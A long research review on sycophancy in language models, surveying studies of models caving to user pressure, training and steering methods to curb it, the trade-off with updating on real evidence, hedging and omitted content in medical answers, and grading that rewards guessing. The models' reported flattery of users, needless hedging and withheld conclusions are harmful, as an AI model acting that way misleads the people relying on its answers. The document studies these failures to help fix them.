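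Other researchers have also found that reasoning helps models tell when to change an answer. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026), written reasoning protected correct answers from a user's influence more than it protected wrong ones. Gupta and colleagues moved an instruction to be concise from the user's objection to the original question. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, then abandoned 43% of its correct answers instead of 55%, while its correction rate barely changed. The demand for a short reply seems to have made this model cave more often, whereas in Lee's experiments it mostly prevented correction. Moving the instruction had no effect on Qwen3-4B, so testers cannot adjust for the instruction's effect with one general rule.

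### Steering a model away from caving

Developers might try to reduce caving by telling a model to stand firm. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Confidence v.s. Critique* by asking Llama 3 8B to review its own answers. A prompt that stressed confidence reduced its average cave rate from 9% to 4%, but also cut its correction rate from 29% to 15%. A prompt that told it to look for errors raised the correction rate to 49% and the cave rate to 32%. Lee's instruction to Qwen3-4B not to change an answer without a reason had no measurable effect on either rate.

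Activation steering changes the model's internal calculations instead of its instructions. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer represents the text so far as long lists of numbers, known as activations. Researchers record the activations in cases where the model shows a behaviour and in cases where it doesn't, average each group, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a steering vector. While the model writes its reply, they add a multiple of this vector to its activations:

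new activations = old activations + α × steering vector

The number α sets how much of the vector researchers add. Suppose, for simplicity, that a layer has only two numbers, which average (3, 1) when the model agrees with the user and (1, 2) when it disagrees. The vector from agreement to disagreement is then (−2, 1). With α = 0.5, researchers would add −1 to the first number and 0.5 to the second, which should make disagreement more likely. If α is too large, the model stops producing sensible text.

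Lee computed a vector pointing from cases where a model had abandoned a correct answer to cases where it had kept one. Adding this vector at one layer of Qwen3-4B reduced the cave rate from 6.1% to zero, but it also reduced the correction rate from 13.8% to 1.5%, and accuracy did not change. Measuring only the cave rate would have suggested that the vector had eliminated sycophancy, when it had made the model stubborn. The vector had only a weak effect in Qwen3-8B, and in OLMo-2 7B Lee could not distinguish its effect from that of a random vector.

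Lee then tried steering Qwen3-4B only when a separate predictor judged that its first answer was correct. This improved accuracy by at most 0.4 points, whereas a perfect predictor would have improved it by 6.9 points. So the main difficulty is knowing when the model is right, and making the model firmer does not address that.

The steering results for the Qwen models come from tests in which they answered without reasoning, because longer replies would have cost too much to run. Caving and correction seem most closely linked under those conditions. Lee trained a predictor on activations from wrong answers only, to identify which of those answers a model would correct. When replies were short, the same predictor also helped identify which correct answers the model would abandon. With full replies, it added no information beyond the model's confidence. Steering might therefore be more selective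 when a model has room to reason, but Lee has not tested this.

### Agreement with both sides

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) uses a different two-sided test. In separate conversations, a user states each of two opposing views and asks whether the model agrees. A model that agrees both that cats are better pets than dogs and that dogs are better than cats is probably just agreeing with whoever is asking. A one-sided test can mistake a stable preference for sycophancy. Llama-3-8B-Instruct agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies but only 16% of the time with the opposite view, so it seems to have consistently preferred books.

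Buchan wrote opposing statements on 25 topics, including six scientific or historical facts, and told the model to respond as a friend in casual conversation and to begin with yes or no. The model agreed with both sides more than 60% of the time on seven topics, nearly all of them matters of taste. Buchan counted agreement on these topics as sycophantic, then steered the model with a vector pointing from agreement to disagreement.

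Steering reduced sycophantic agreement by 89%, from 93% of responses to roughly 10%. It also reduced agreement with correct facts by 14% among those the model originally affirmed about 96% of the time, and by 20% across all six. The steered model was less likely to agree that the Earth is round or that vaccines do not cause autism. Buchan would have missed this damage by testing only the false versions of these statements, because the model rejected them nearly every time with or without steering.

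The vector was much more selective than Lee's, which removed almost all correction along with caving. A random vector produced a difference of only 7 percentage points between the two kinds of agreement, compared with 75 for the real one. But Buchan mostly compares opinions with facts. The model may have little basis for preferring tea to coffee, so a small push can reverse its response, whereas its training text overwhelmingly supports a round Earth. Buchan acknowledges that the test may measure how shallow the model's agreement is rather than sycophancy. Researchers could separate the two by checking whether steering also weakens agreement with true but obscure statements.

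The sycophancy in this experiment also depended heavily on the prompt. When Buchan repeated part of the test without the instruction to act as a friend, agreement on the sycophantic topics fell from 93% to 5% before any steering. Weaker steering reduced agreement with correct facts from 100% to 70% under this neutral prompt, but only from 100% to 97% under the friendly one. Steering therefore did more harm where there was little sycophancy to remove. This result comes from ten responses to each of three facts, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

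Lee and Buchan each studied compressed versions of small models, with at most about eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). When Buchan tried the same steering method on another small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, sycophantic agreement fell only from 96% to 85%, too little for a useful comparison. Both studies also relied on multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions. These can't measure whether a model corrects part of an answer or explains what would settle the question, as it can in ordinary use.

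### Adding evidence to the test

Lee's correction rate measures how often a model finds its own mistake after an objection that contains no information. A model should also update on good evidence, but neither Lee nor Buchan supplied any. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) therefore used two kinds of reply. When a model was right, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure. When it was wrong, it received a reference note with relevant evidence.

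Averaged over four sets of questions, Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 71% of its correct answers under pressure and corrected 61% of its wrong ones after reading the note. Qwen3-8B abandoned only 17% and corrected 54%. It resisted pressure far better and still used evidence nearly as often, as a steadfast model should. However, Qwen's correction rate fell to 40% when the same text appeared as the user's own opinion. A model may have good reason to trust a reference work more than a user, but the evidence was the same in both cases.

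In *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence*, He, Xu and colleagues (2026) put user pressure and evidence into the same prompt. A passage supports one answer, the user insists on another, and the model originally gave a third, so its new response shows which influence prevailed. He and colleagues then had the model mark which words were pressure and which were information, and adjusted how strongly each group affected its answer. Responses that followed the user fell from 22.5% to 5.5%, and those that followed the passage rose from 44% to 58%. Unlike Lee's steering, this method improved both results at once, perhaps because it acted on particular words instead of a general tendency to change answers. But the passages that contradicted the model were deliberately false, and the benchmark counts following them as correct, so it rewards a model for relying on the text it receives, whether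 or not that text is credible.

Much larger models can also score low on sycophancy because they are stubborn. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) measured how often models adopted a suggested answer that contradicted their own. Half of the suggested answers were correct. When the user suggested the answer, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, so Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic. But when the suggestion came from a source that the prompt described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook, Opus 5 still adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 hardly distinguished between an unsupported opinion and a reliable source. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that part of the difference between the models may be that Opus 5 was more certain of its original answers.

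All of these tests use short exchanges, whereas real users may keep objecting and produce their evidence late. Pulipaka and colleagues built 500 longer scenarios in which another AI system plays the user. In one, a team leader suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. If the leader only insists, the model should keep saying that nobody has shown intent. If the leader produces a verified message in which the colleague admits it, the model should change its view. Separate rules cover the two cases, so a model cannot pass both by always yielding or always refusing. A third AI system scores the conversations, and its scores are reliable only if it can tell good evidence from insistence.

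## What training against sycophancy does to warranted updating

Developers usually train a model out of sycophancy with examples in which the user is wrong and the right response is to disagree. From these examples, a model could learn to ignore an opinion unless good evidence supports it, or it could learn to distrust users. Both rules fit the training examples equally well, and they lead to different responses only when a user is right or brings evidence.

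Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose a definition that distinguishes sycophancy from warranted updating. They call a response sycophantic only if the user expresses a belief or preference, the model shifts towards it, and the shift makes the response less well grounded, for example by dropping a needed correction. A model that changes its answer because of new evidence meets the first two conditions but not the third. Training that penalizes every shift towards the user therefore also penalizes warranted updating.

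### Fine-tuning on opinions that carry no information

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples, making the answer in each example more probable. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) built an early set of this kind by turning labelled texts from 17 public datasets into true or false claims, such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. Each prompt also included an invented professor who agreed or disagreed with the claim. The professor's opinion was unrelated to whether the claim was true, so the model could do well only by ignoring it.

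They then removed any claims that a model misjudged when no professor was present. On claims a model cannot classify as true or false, the correct answer agrees with the professor in some examples and disagrees in others, with no pattern the model can detect, so it may learn to guess. Without this filtering, one of the larger models behaved erratically in later tests.

After training against sycophancy, Google's Flan-PaLM models, now long out of date, repeated users' opinions on questions with no right answer 5 to 10% less often. The larger models also stopped endorsing absurd sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956,446, when a user endorsed them. The smallest model instead agreed with every false sum. But all the sums in the test were false, so a model that had learned to reject every sum would have scored perfectly. Wei and colleagues say they did not test correct sums because their models could not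 reliably recognise them even without a user's opinion.

An opinion with no connection to the truth is nondiagnostic evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1. Real users are often better informed than that. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 50%, answer B 30%, and other answers the remaining 20%. A user then suggests B, and users are four times as likely to suggest B when it is right as when it is wrong:

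odds of B after the suggestion = (0.3 ÷ 0.7) × 4 ≈ 1.7

B now has a probability of about 63%, so the model should switch. A model that has learned to treat users' opinions as uninformative will keep A. If the model had started with 90% for A and 5% for B, the same suggestion would have raised B only to about 17%, and keeping A would have been right. The invented professors cannot teach a model this difference, because their opinions are uninformative and the model can already judge the remaining claims.

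### Preference pairs that reward holding firm

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, one of which the developers have marked as better. It adjusts the model to reduce this loss:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p₁ ÷ q₁) − log(p₂ ÷ q₂)])

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities the model now gives the better and worse replies, and q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities it gave them before training. The function σ turns a number into a probability, and β controls how strongly training holds the model near its starting point. If training doubles the probability of the better reply and halves that of the worse one, the part in square brackets rises from 0 to about 1.39. With β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.63.

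To reduce sycophancy, developers can write prompts in which a user objects to a correct answer, then pair a better reply that keeps the answer with a worse one that gives in. The training loss doesn't include the reason one reply is better, so if the better reply keeps the original answer in every pair, the model can reduce its loss by repeating its first answer whatever the user writes.

One precaution is to include users who are right. To keep the model from collapsing into "always disagree", *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) turned each trivia question into two pairs, one with a user who believed a wrong answer and one with a user who believed the correct one. Blanket disagreement no longer works with this balance, but the user is right exactly half the time and offers no evidence, so the model still has no reason to learn when a user deserves attention.

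Developers can also have graders score replies against written instructions. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists instructions meant to suppress values such as compliance with the user. One of them penalizes replies that "defer to the user's authority without verification", so a model can still agree with a user after checking the claim. Others reward replies that question the user's account or correct the user bluntly. A grader can immediately recognise bluntness and disagreement but may not know whether a correction is right. A model could then score well by disagreeing, just as the weak adviser could look able by recommending the less likely option.

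### Rewarding the reasoning

Reinforcement learning can instead train a model to reason its way to a correct answer. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method, the model writes several replies to the same question, each with its reasoning, and receives a reward for each correct final answer. Training then makes replies that scored above the group's average more probable. This is close to outcome accountability, because the model gets the same reward whether it keeps a correct answer out of habit or after checking it.

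Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, added a reward for each step of the reasoning. Their method, SMART, first explores many possible lines of reasoning, trying more alternatives where the model is less certain. Each step earns a reward for reducing uncertainty about the answer:

progress reward = uncertainty before the step − uncertainty after it

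They measure uncertainty as entropy, which is 1 bit when two answers are equally likely and about 0.47 bits when one has a probability of 90%. A step that moves the model from the first state to the second therefore receives a reward of about 0.53 before rescaling. Entropy measures only how sure the model is, so a separate reward for a correct final answer is needed to discourage confident mistakes. Reinforcement learning then uses both rewards, much as the hybrid system in the forecasting tournament combined process and accuracy.

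To test for overcorrection, Beigi and colleagues took 1,000 questions that the models had first answered wrongly. A simulated user then suggested the correct answer and added "I am not sure". The table shows how often three older models accepted these suggestions, next to their accuracy on other questions where the user suggested something false. All figures are percentages.

| Method | User wrong, Llama 2 | User wrong, Mistral | User wrong, Qwen2.5 | User right, Llama 2 | User right, Mistral | User right, Qwen2.5 |
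|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to think step by step | 4.2 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 75.2 | 60.9 | 73.3 |
| Fine-tuning on Wei's kind of data | 20.1 | 23.8 | 21.6 | 35.2 | 27.4 | 46.7 |
| GRPO | 28.0 | 31.4 | 37.0 | 47.8 | 35.9 | 50.2 |
| SMART | 48.4 | 42.6 | 50.3 | 72.1 | 64.8 | 79.6 |

The fine-tuned models rejected most correct suggestions, yet they were still right less than a quarter of the time when the user was wrong. GRPO did better on both counts, and SMART did much better. Models trained with SMART were nearly as accurate after a false suggestion as with no suggestion. Although the user was mistaken in every situation Beigi and colleagues set up for training, rewards for useful reasoning seem to have kept the models from simply learning to distrust users.

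The test has no results for untrained models answering in their usual way, so it cannot show exactly how much each method reduced acceptance. The prompt to think step by step is the nearest comparison, but it may have made the models more willing to accept a suggestion. A hesitant suggestion without evidence is also a weak reason to change an answer, so a model that was fairly sure of its first answer could reasonably reject it.

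SMART also depended partly on familiar wording. With SMART, Llama 2 was right 52% of the time after the standard objection, "I don't think that's right, are you sure", but 39% of the time when the user expressed the same doubt in other words. With GRPO, accuracy fell from 37% to 17%.

### Training on pressure, on evidence and on both

The users in Beigi and colleagues' study gave no reasons, whereas Ma and colleagues tested how training changes a model's use of evidence. They used DPO to train four small models in three ways: on pairs that rewarded keeping a correct answer under pressure, on pairs that rewarded accepting evidence, and on both sets together. The evidence appeared either as a reference note or as the user's own claim. Before and after training, they measured how often the models abandoned correct answers under pressure (yielding) and how often they corrected wrong ones after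 reading evidence (updating).

The table shows the changes in Llama-3.1-8B's rates, in percentage points. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, PopQA has questions about obscure people and things, EX-FEVER has claims to judge as true or false, and AQuA has algebra problems with five answer options.

| Questions and training | Yielding | Updating, reference note | Updating, user's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
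| TruthfulQA, pressure only | −26.6 | +0.1 | −3.0 |
| TruthfulQA, both | −20.8 | +11.9 | +11.9 |
| PopQA, pressure only | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 |
| PopQA, both | −46.9 | +13.5 | +20.1 |
| EX-FEVER, pressure only | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| EX-FEVER, both | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |
| AQuA, pressure only | −25.9 | −18.3 | −53.2 |
| AQuA, both | +11.1 | +7.3 | −0.2 |

On EX-FEVER, training Llama-3.1 to resist pressure reduced yielding by 33 points and warranted updating by about 50. This is the study's most dramatic result, but true-or-false questions probably exaggerate it. On these questions, a model that reverses its answer after any reply will score 100% for both yielding and updating. Llama-3.1 came close to this before training, abandoning 91% of its correct answers and correcting 80% of its wrong ones. Some of the updating it lost may therefore have been indiscriminate reversal rather than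 a response to evidence.

The damage evidently depends on the task. On PopQA, the model has to find a name in the note, so just reversing its answer does not help. The same kind of training reduced yielding by 42 points there and improved updating. PopQA and EX-FEVER have the largest test sets, with 1,000 questions each, so neither result is likely to be due to chance.

The algebra results look more like distrust of the user. Updating fell by 18 points when the evidence came as a reference note and by 53 points when the same text came as the user's opinion. Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, showed a similar pattern on PopQA, losing 3 points with the note and 16 with the user's claim. A model that judged evidence on its merits would not have lost so much more when the same evidence came from the user. Llama-3.1's losses on EX-FEVER do not fit this explanation, since they were slightly larger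 with the note.

Pressure training made the two Llama models and Gemma yield less often on all four question sets. In nine of these 12 combinations of model and question set, at least one measure of updating got worse, though some of the declines were only a point or two. Qwen3-8B seldom yielded before training, and the same training made it yield more often on all four sets. When Ma and colleagues instead rewarded Llama-3.1 only for accepting evidence in algebra, its updating from notes improved by 15 points, but its yielding also rose by 12 points.

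Training on pairs about both evidence and pressure removed much of the trade-off. On EX-FEVER, Llama-3.1 kept most of the reduction in yielding and lost none of its updating. But in seven of the 16 combinations across all four models, training still improved one behaviour and worsened the other, or failed to improve both. On algebra, Llama-3.1's yielding rose. Its combined set had 875 pairs about evidence and only 336 about pressure, so a different balance might have worked better there.

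The trade-off also appeared when Ma and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning on the better replies. On EX-FEVER, this form of pressure training lowered Llama-3.1's accuracy by 14 points, even before anyone challenged its answers.

The evidence supported the correct answer in every case, so a model that accepted every note would have scored perfectly for updating. The results therefore cannot show whether training made models better at telling strong evidence from weak.

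### Users, credible sources and audiences

Much larger models may face the same trade-off. In Shapira and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5 followed both users and credible sources far less often than Claude Sonnet 5. But the two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison cannot show that training against sycophancy made Opus 5 less responsive.

Shapira and colleagues therefore also changed individual models' behaviour, using steering or instructions not to be too agreeable. The instructions mentioned only the user, yet the models also became less willing to follow credible sources. The reductions in yielding to users and in following sources were closely correlated, at 0.87 among the frontier models and 0.90 among two small open models. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to avoid being "overly agreeable" reduced its yielding from 57% to 22%, but it also lowered the model's score on ordinary exam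 questions from 57% to 36%, even though no user had expressed an opinion about them.

Without such interventions, the frontier models distinguished between sources. They followed a false claim more often when an expert or a textbook supported it than when the user did. They also followed it more often as the source's stated accuracy rose from 20% to 90%. When a professor and the user endorsed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the professor. Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy about facts is part of a generally useful process, in which models revise their answers in response to what they read. The process goes wrong when models give an unsupported opinion too much weight.

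People usually flatter a superior because the superior will hear them. To test for something similar in models, Shapira and colleagues told them either that the user would see the answer and could respond, or that only a private grader would see it. In both cases, the researchers told the models that the score depended only on factual correctness. Separate checks confirmed that the models understood who would see the answer and could use this information when it mattered.

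The user's false belief influenced answers by about the same amount in both conditions, which counts against a close analogy with human impression management. The students in the 1989 experiment on political attitudes adjusted their views to a partner they expected to talk to, whereas these models deferred to a user who would never read their answer. But human approval could still be responsible for sycophancy, because a habit of agreement that raters rewarded during training could persist even when the user will not read the answer.

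### Components that yielding and updating share

Training against sycophancy may damage updating because the two behaviours rely on the same parts of the model. Shapira and colleagues looked for individual parameters, called weights, that support sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They estimated how much harder it would be for the model to produce its sycophantic answers if they set a particular weight w to zero:

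predicted increase in loss = −w × (change in loss per unit of w)

For example, if w is 0.5 and the loss falls by 0.2 for each unit that w rises, setting w to zero should increase the loss by 0.1, making the sycophantic answer less likely. The researchers protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, then set the 1,000 highest-scoring remaining weights to zero, about one in ten million of those they could have chosen.

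On new questions, Llama-3.1-8B then gave in to users 37.5% of the time, down from 57.4%. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size had no effect. The model's scores on most other tasks barely changed, and it could still learn the meaning of made-up labels from a few examples.

Removing the weights also made Llama-3.1 less responsive to reliable sources, even though none of the examples used to select the weights included a reliable source. When the model was wrong and a reliable source gave the correct answer, the average rise in the log-odds of that answer fell by 53%, from 6.14 to 2.86. The influence of a user's wrong suggestion fell by only 35%. In Qwen2.5, by contrast, removing the weights reduced the influence of wrong suggestions by 42% and that of reliable corrections by 25%, so the intervention was somewhat selective in that model.

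Shapira and colleagues then repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources. Of the 1,000 weights they found, 39% in Llama-3.1 and 30% in Qwen2.5 were also on the original list. Repeating the original search with different examples of sycophancy gave overlaps of 85% and 70%, while a search based on recalling facts gave about 1%. The two behaviours therefore seem to share some weights, but far from all.

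Ma and colleagues found a larger overlap among neurons, the units that combine a model's activations. Of the 50 neurons most important for each behaviour on TruthfulQA, 32 to 45 were the same, depending on the model. But they measured both behaviours against a conversation with no second message, so some of the shared neurons may respond to any follow-up, even one that contains neither pressure nor evidence.

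Ma and colleagues also compared the directions in which pressure and evidence moved each model's activations. The average similarity ranged from 0.40 to 0.84, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Lee obtained 0.785 in a similar comparison between caving and correction, but withdrew the measurement after finding that randomly shuffled labels produced values of 0.6 to 0.9. Ma and colleagues calculated their directions differently, so their result may still hold, but it needs the same check with shuffled labels.

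Models may contain the information needed for a more selective method. Buchan found that activations followed largely different patterns when a model agreed with facts and when it agreed on matters of taste. The steering vector affected both patterns equally because it came from the average difference between agreement and disagreement. A crude intervention can therefore change two behaviours together even though the model represents them separately.

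### Whether short replies create the trade-off

Lee suggests that the conflict between resisting pressure and accepting correction comes partly from testing models that cannot finish their reasoning. Shapira and colleagues told models to return only the letter of an option, so Opus 5 might have distinguished better between users and credible sources if it had been able to write out its reasoning. Ma and colleagues also scored the options directly when they steered their models, without letting the models write a reply.

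Reply length cannot easily explain everything. GRPO rewards models for written reasoning, yet after GRPO training, the models in Beigi and colleagues' study accepted only 36 to 50% of correct suggestions. The untrained models that reasoned step by step accepted more correct suggestions but hardly ever resisted false ones. Lee's results with longer replies were more encouraging, perhaps because most of the models were newer, or because the user objected without suggesting another answer that the model could try to justify.

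Ma and colleagues' training also damaged updating on EX-FEVER but improved it on PopQA, which would be hard to explain if short replies alone caused the trade-off. Lee did not train any models. The best reading for now is that short replies exaggerate the trade-off and careless training makes it worse. Researchers could check this by training models as Ma and colleagues did, then measuring both rates with short and full replies.

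### Refusing to update and contradicting a correct user

A model that refuses to update keeps its own wrong answer despite a good reason to change it, while a contrarian model rejects a correct answer that it would have given if the user had said nothing. In the earlier example, a well-informed user's suggestion warranted a likelihood ratio of 4. A model that ignores the user applies a ratio of 1. A contrarian model applies a ratio below 1, so the user's suggestion makes it less likely to give that answer.

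Ma and colleagues showed that training can make models refuse to update, and Beigi and colleagues' results suggest the same. Neither study tested for contrarian behaviour. In both, whenever the user was right, the model had started with a wrong answer, so a model that rejected the user's answer may only have been keeping its own. Wei and colleagues could have detected contrarian behaviour by testing correct sums, but they did not test any.

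The claim that training against sycophancy makes models contradict correct users is plausible but unproven. The closest evidence is Buchan's finding that a steered model agreed less often that the Earth is round, but that came from steering rather than training, and the vector may simply have made "no" more likely. Researchers could test the claim by taking questions that a model answers correctly on its own, adding a user who states the same answer, and comparing how often the model rejects it before and after training.

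### More selective remedies

Ma and colleagues tried to separate the two behaviours by steering. They calculated one direction for yielding and another for updating, then removed from each the part that it shared with the other. Suppose that the yielding direction is (2, 2) and the updating direction is (3, 0). The part of the yielding direction that points the same way as updating is (2, 0):

adjusted yielding direction = (2, 2) − (2, 0) = (0, 2)

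In principle, researchers can now push a model along the adjusted direction without moving it along the updating one.

Ma and colleagues tested 36 combinations of model, location and goal on TruthfulQA, and called a result selective if yielding did not rise and both measures of updating improved. The adjustment raised the number of selective results from five to ten. In the best selective result for Llama-3.1, yielding fell by 9.4 points, while updating rose by 4.5 points with the note and 1.5 with the user's claim. But the test set had only 120 questions, so the 1.5-point gain came from a single answer. When researchers choose the best of many settings on so few questions, some will look selective by chance. Ma and colleagues describe the experiment as preliminary.

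Other methods have produced larger improvements. A method from He and colleagues, which adjusts the influence of particular words in the prompt, reduced models' deference to the user and increased their use of a supplied passage. SMART made models more resistant to false suggestions and more open to correct ones than ordinary fine-tuning did. Training on pressure and evidence together is simpler than either method, and it worked well for Llama-3.1 on three of Ma's four question sets.

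A better training set would also vary how much the user or source deserves to be believed. It could include well-informed users who give no reasons, confident users who offer bad arguments, and official-looking notes that are wrong. Bad arguments deserve particular attention because in Shapira and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B gave in about 90% of the time when users merely asserted a reason, such as that the question's wording ruled out the other options. The instruction that had cut its ordinary yielding to 22% lowered this rate only to 79%.

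## Hedging and needless disagreement in current assistants

Besides giving in to a user or contradicting one, an assistant can hedge, which means withholding a conclusion that the evidence supports. Suppose a tenant uploads her lease and asks whether she can leave with 30 days' notice. If one clause plainly allows this, a good answer is "yes, unless you have signed a later amendment". This answer shows calibrated uncertainty because it is as firm as the evidence allows and names what could change it. An assistant that says only that leases vary and that she should see a lawyer is hedging. But if another clause required 60 days, the assistant would be right to call the lease unclear.

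Researchers cannot measure hedging just by counting cautious phrases. They also have to know how certain the answer should be, which is rarely easy to establish.

### Irrelevant text in medical cases

Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026), in *When to Stop Asking*, found such questions in the scoring systems that doctors use to make decisions. One, CHADS₂, estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. A total of two or more means high risk.

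An 80-year-old with heart failure already has two points, so nothing else about her can change the conclusion. Watanabe and colleagues call such a case determinable. Another patient has high blood pressure but no heart failure or diabetes, and his age and stroke history are missing. His total could be from one to four, so his case is undeterminable until somebody finds out more.

The researchers built 120 pairs of cases from 15 scoring systems. Each pair contained one determinable and one undeterminable case with the same number of missing facts, and the model had to pick the determinable one. They then added a short irrelevant sentence to one of the cases, for example about a drug allergy or the family's medical history. The table shows the percentage of wrong choices for five models, where random guessing would give 50%.

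| Model | Reasoning | No added text | Added to determinable case | Added to undeterminable case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Off | 34.2 | 47.5 | 26.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | On | 1.7 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Off | 42.5 | 55.8 | 39.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | On | 12.5 | 14.2 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Off | 34.2 | 54.2 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | On | 10.0 | 20.8 | 10.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Off | 37.5 | 61.7 | 27.5 |
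| Qwen3.5-9B | On | 16.7 | 19.2 | 21.7 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Off | 37.5 | 50.0 | 30.8 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | On | 20.0 | 23.3 | 19.2 |

Without reasoning, every model made more mistakes when the irrelevant sentence was in the determinable case and fewer when it was in the other one. The sentence made either case look less complete, much as irrelevant facts dilute people's predictions. Reasoning removed most of this effect. For GPT-5.5, the gap between the last two columns fell from 21 percentage points to zero, but for Qwen3.5-27B a gap of 10 points remained. Doubling or quadrupling a case's length with irrelevant text increased the effect in the models that did not reason, and some of it remained in Claude Opus 4.5 even with reasoning.

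Adding a relevant fact had the opposite effect. Models became more likely to pick whichever case contained the extra fact, even though the researchers chose facts that left the undeterminable case undeterminable. Reasoning did not reliably help. With reasoning on, Claude Opus 4.5 chose wrongly 23.3% of the time after a relevant fact was added to the undeterminable case, up from 12.5%. The models seem to have treated more relevant information as a sign that they had enough. A model with this habit may conclude too early when it has many facts, and order needless tests when a few facts have already settled the question.

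The experiment forced models to choose between two cases, which limits what it can show about hedging. Models could not decline to answer, so their errors were easier to interpret, but a model that picks the wrong case might still give a firm and correct answer about a single patient. The cases were also short and artificial.

### Judges that ignore irrelevant context

In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026), irrelevant text made little difference to how accurately 13 models judged whether users' requests were safe, a job that developers increasingly give to AI systems. Some of the requests contained slang or referred to events that the models had probably not met in training. The researchers added either an explanation of the unfamiliar term or one that belonged to a different request. The right explanation raised the models' average F1 score,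 a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, by 0.06, and the wrong one caused no notable drop.

The same judges also tended to ignore instructions, so this may not be good judgment. When Alloula and colleagues changed the definition of "unsafe", the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts on a set of multilingual requests, but they changed about 5%. They followed the altered definitions more than twice as well when the researchers replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with 1 and 2, so they had understood the definitions. Their training had apparently fixed how they interpreted the word "unsafe".

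A fixed opinion can make a judge resist irrelevant text as well as good reasons to change its verdict. Judges that changed more verdicts after a relevant explanation also tended to change more after an irrelevant one. Judges changed their verdicts more often on requests with rare words, which they had presumably learned less about. This may explain why irrelevant text mattered in the medical study, where each case required a fresh calculation, so no model could have learned the answer in advance. But the two studies also measured different things. An F1 score can stay the same even when individual verdicts change in both directions, whereas Watanabe and colleagues looked specifically for a shift in one direction.

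### Answers that leave out the useful part

An assistant can also withhold a conclusion without using cautious wording. In *MIRA*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked five models 60 low-risk medical questions, such as who can have the HPV vaccine and how it protects them. They varied the language (English or Chinese), the formality and how much medical knowledge the wording suggested, producing 4,320 prompts. Another AI model scored the answers from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). On a sample of 230 answers, its scores for missing content matched a human's exactly 82% of the time and never differed by more than one point.

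The models almost never evaded the question or added disclaimers. Each averaged about 1.00, the best possible score, on both measures. Two medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in the sample. But the answers often left out something a patient would need to decide what to do, such as a threshold, a time limit or the next step. Average scores for these omissions ranged from 2.16 for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 2.95 for Llama 3.3 70B, with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at about 2.3.

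All five models gave less complete answers to questions in less technical language. The average difference was only 0.12 points, but it disadvantages people who may find it hardest to work out what is missing. Xu and colleagues suggest that the models simplify the medical content along with the vocabulary, although they did not test this.

Xu and colleagues also varied who might bear responsibility for an answer. Some prompts cited an authority ("According to ADA guidelines..."), and others released the model from responsibility ("I know you are not a doctor, but..."). If the models had learned defensiveness from professionals who fear blame, releasing them from responsibility should have led to fuller answers. In English, it made answers 0.06 points less complete, and citing an authority made them 0.12 points worse. In Chinese, citing an authority improved answers by 0.03 points, and the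 release from responsibility had no significant effect. These small, inconsistent effects don't support the idea that the models respond to liability as doctors do. The answers also contained too little information, unlike the records of defensive doctors, who tend to write too much.

Four models scored better on missing content when they were told to keep the medical content the same for every user and to avoid stock disclaimers and empty reassurance. Claude improved the most, with its average falling from 2.32 to 2.14 (lower is better), but DeepSeek's average rose from 2.16 to 2.21.

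Xu and colleagues used only low-risk questions and excluded any involving self-harm or an acute crisis, where disclaimers might be much more common. They also did not test whether readers of the shorter answers made worse decisions.

### How grading rewards guessing or silence

Developers choose between versions of a model partly by benchmark scores, so scoring rules can affect how readily models commit to an answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that was asked for Kalai's birthday "if you know" and gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

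Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model can only gain by guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth gave partial credit, but its scoring guide could still rank "I don't know" below an answer containing invented facts.

They propose subtracting points for wrong answers and telling the model how many. If a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs m points, a model that is right with probability p can expect

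expected score from answering = p − (1 − p) × m

Answering beats silence when this is above zero. To make a model answer only if it is more than t confident, the penalty must be

m = t ÷ (1 − t)

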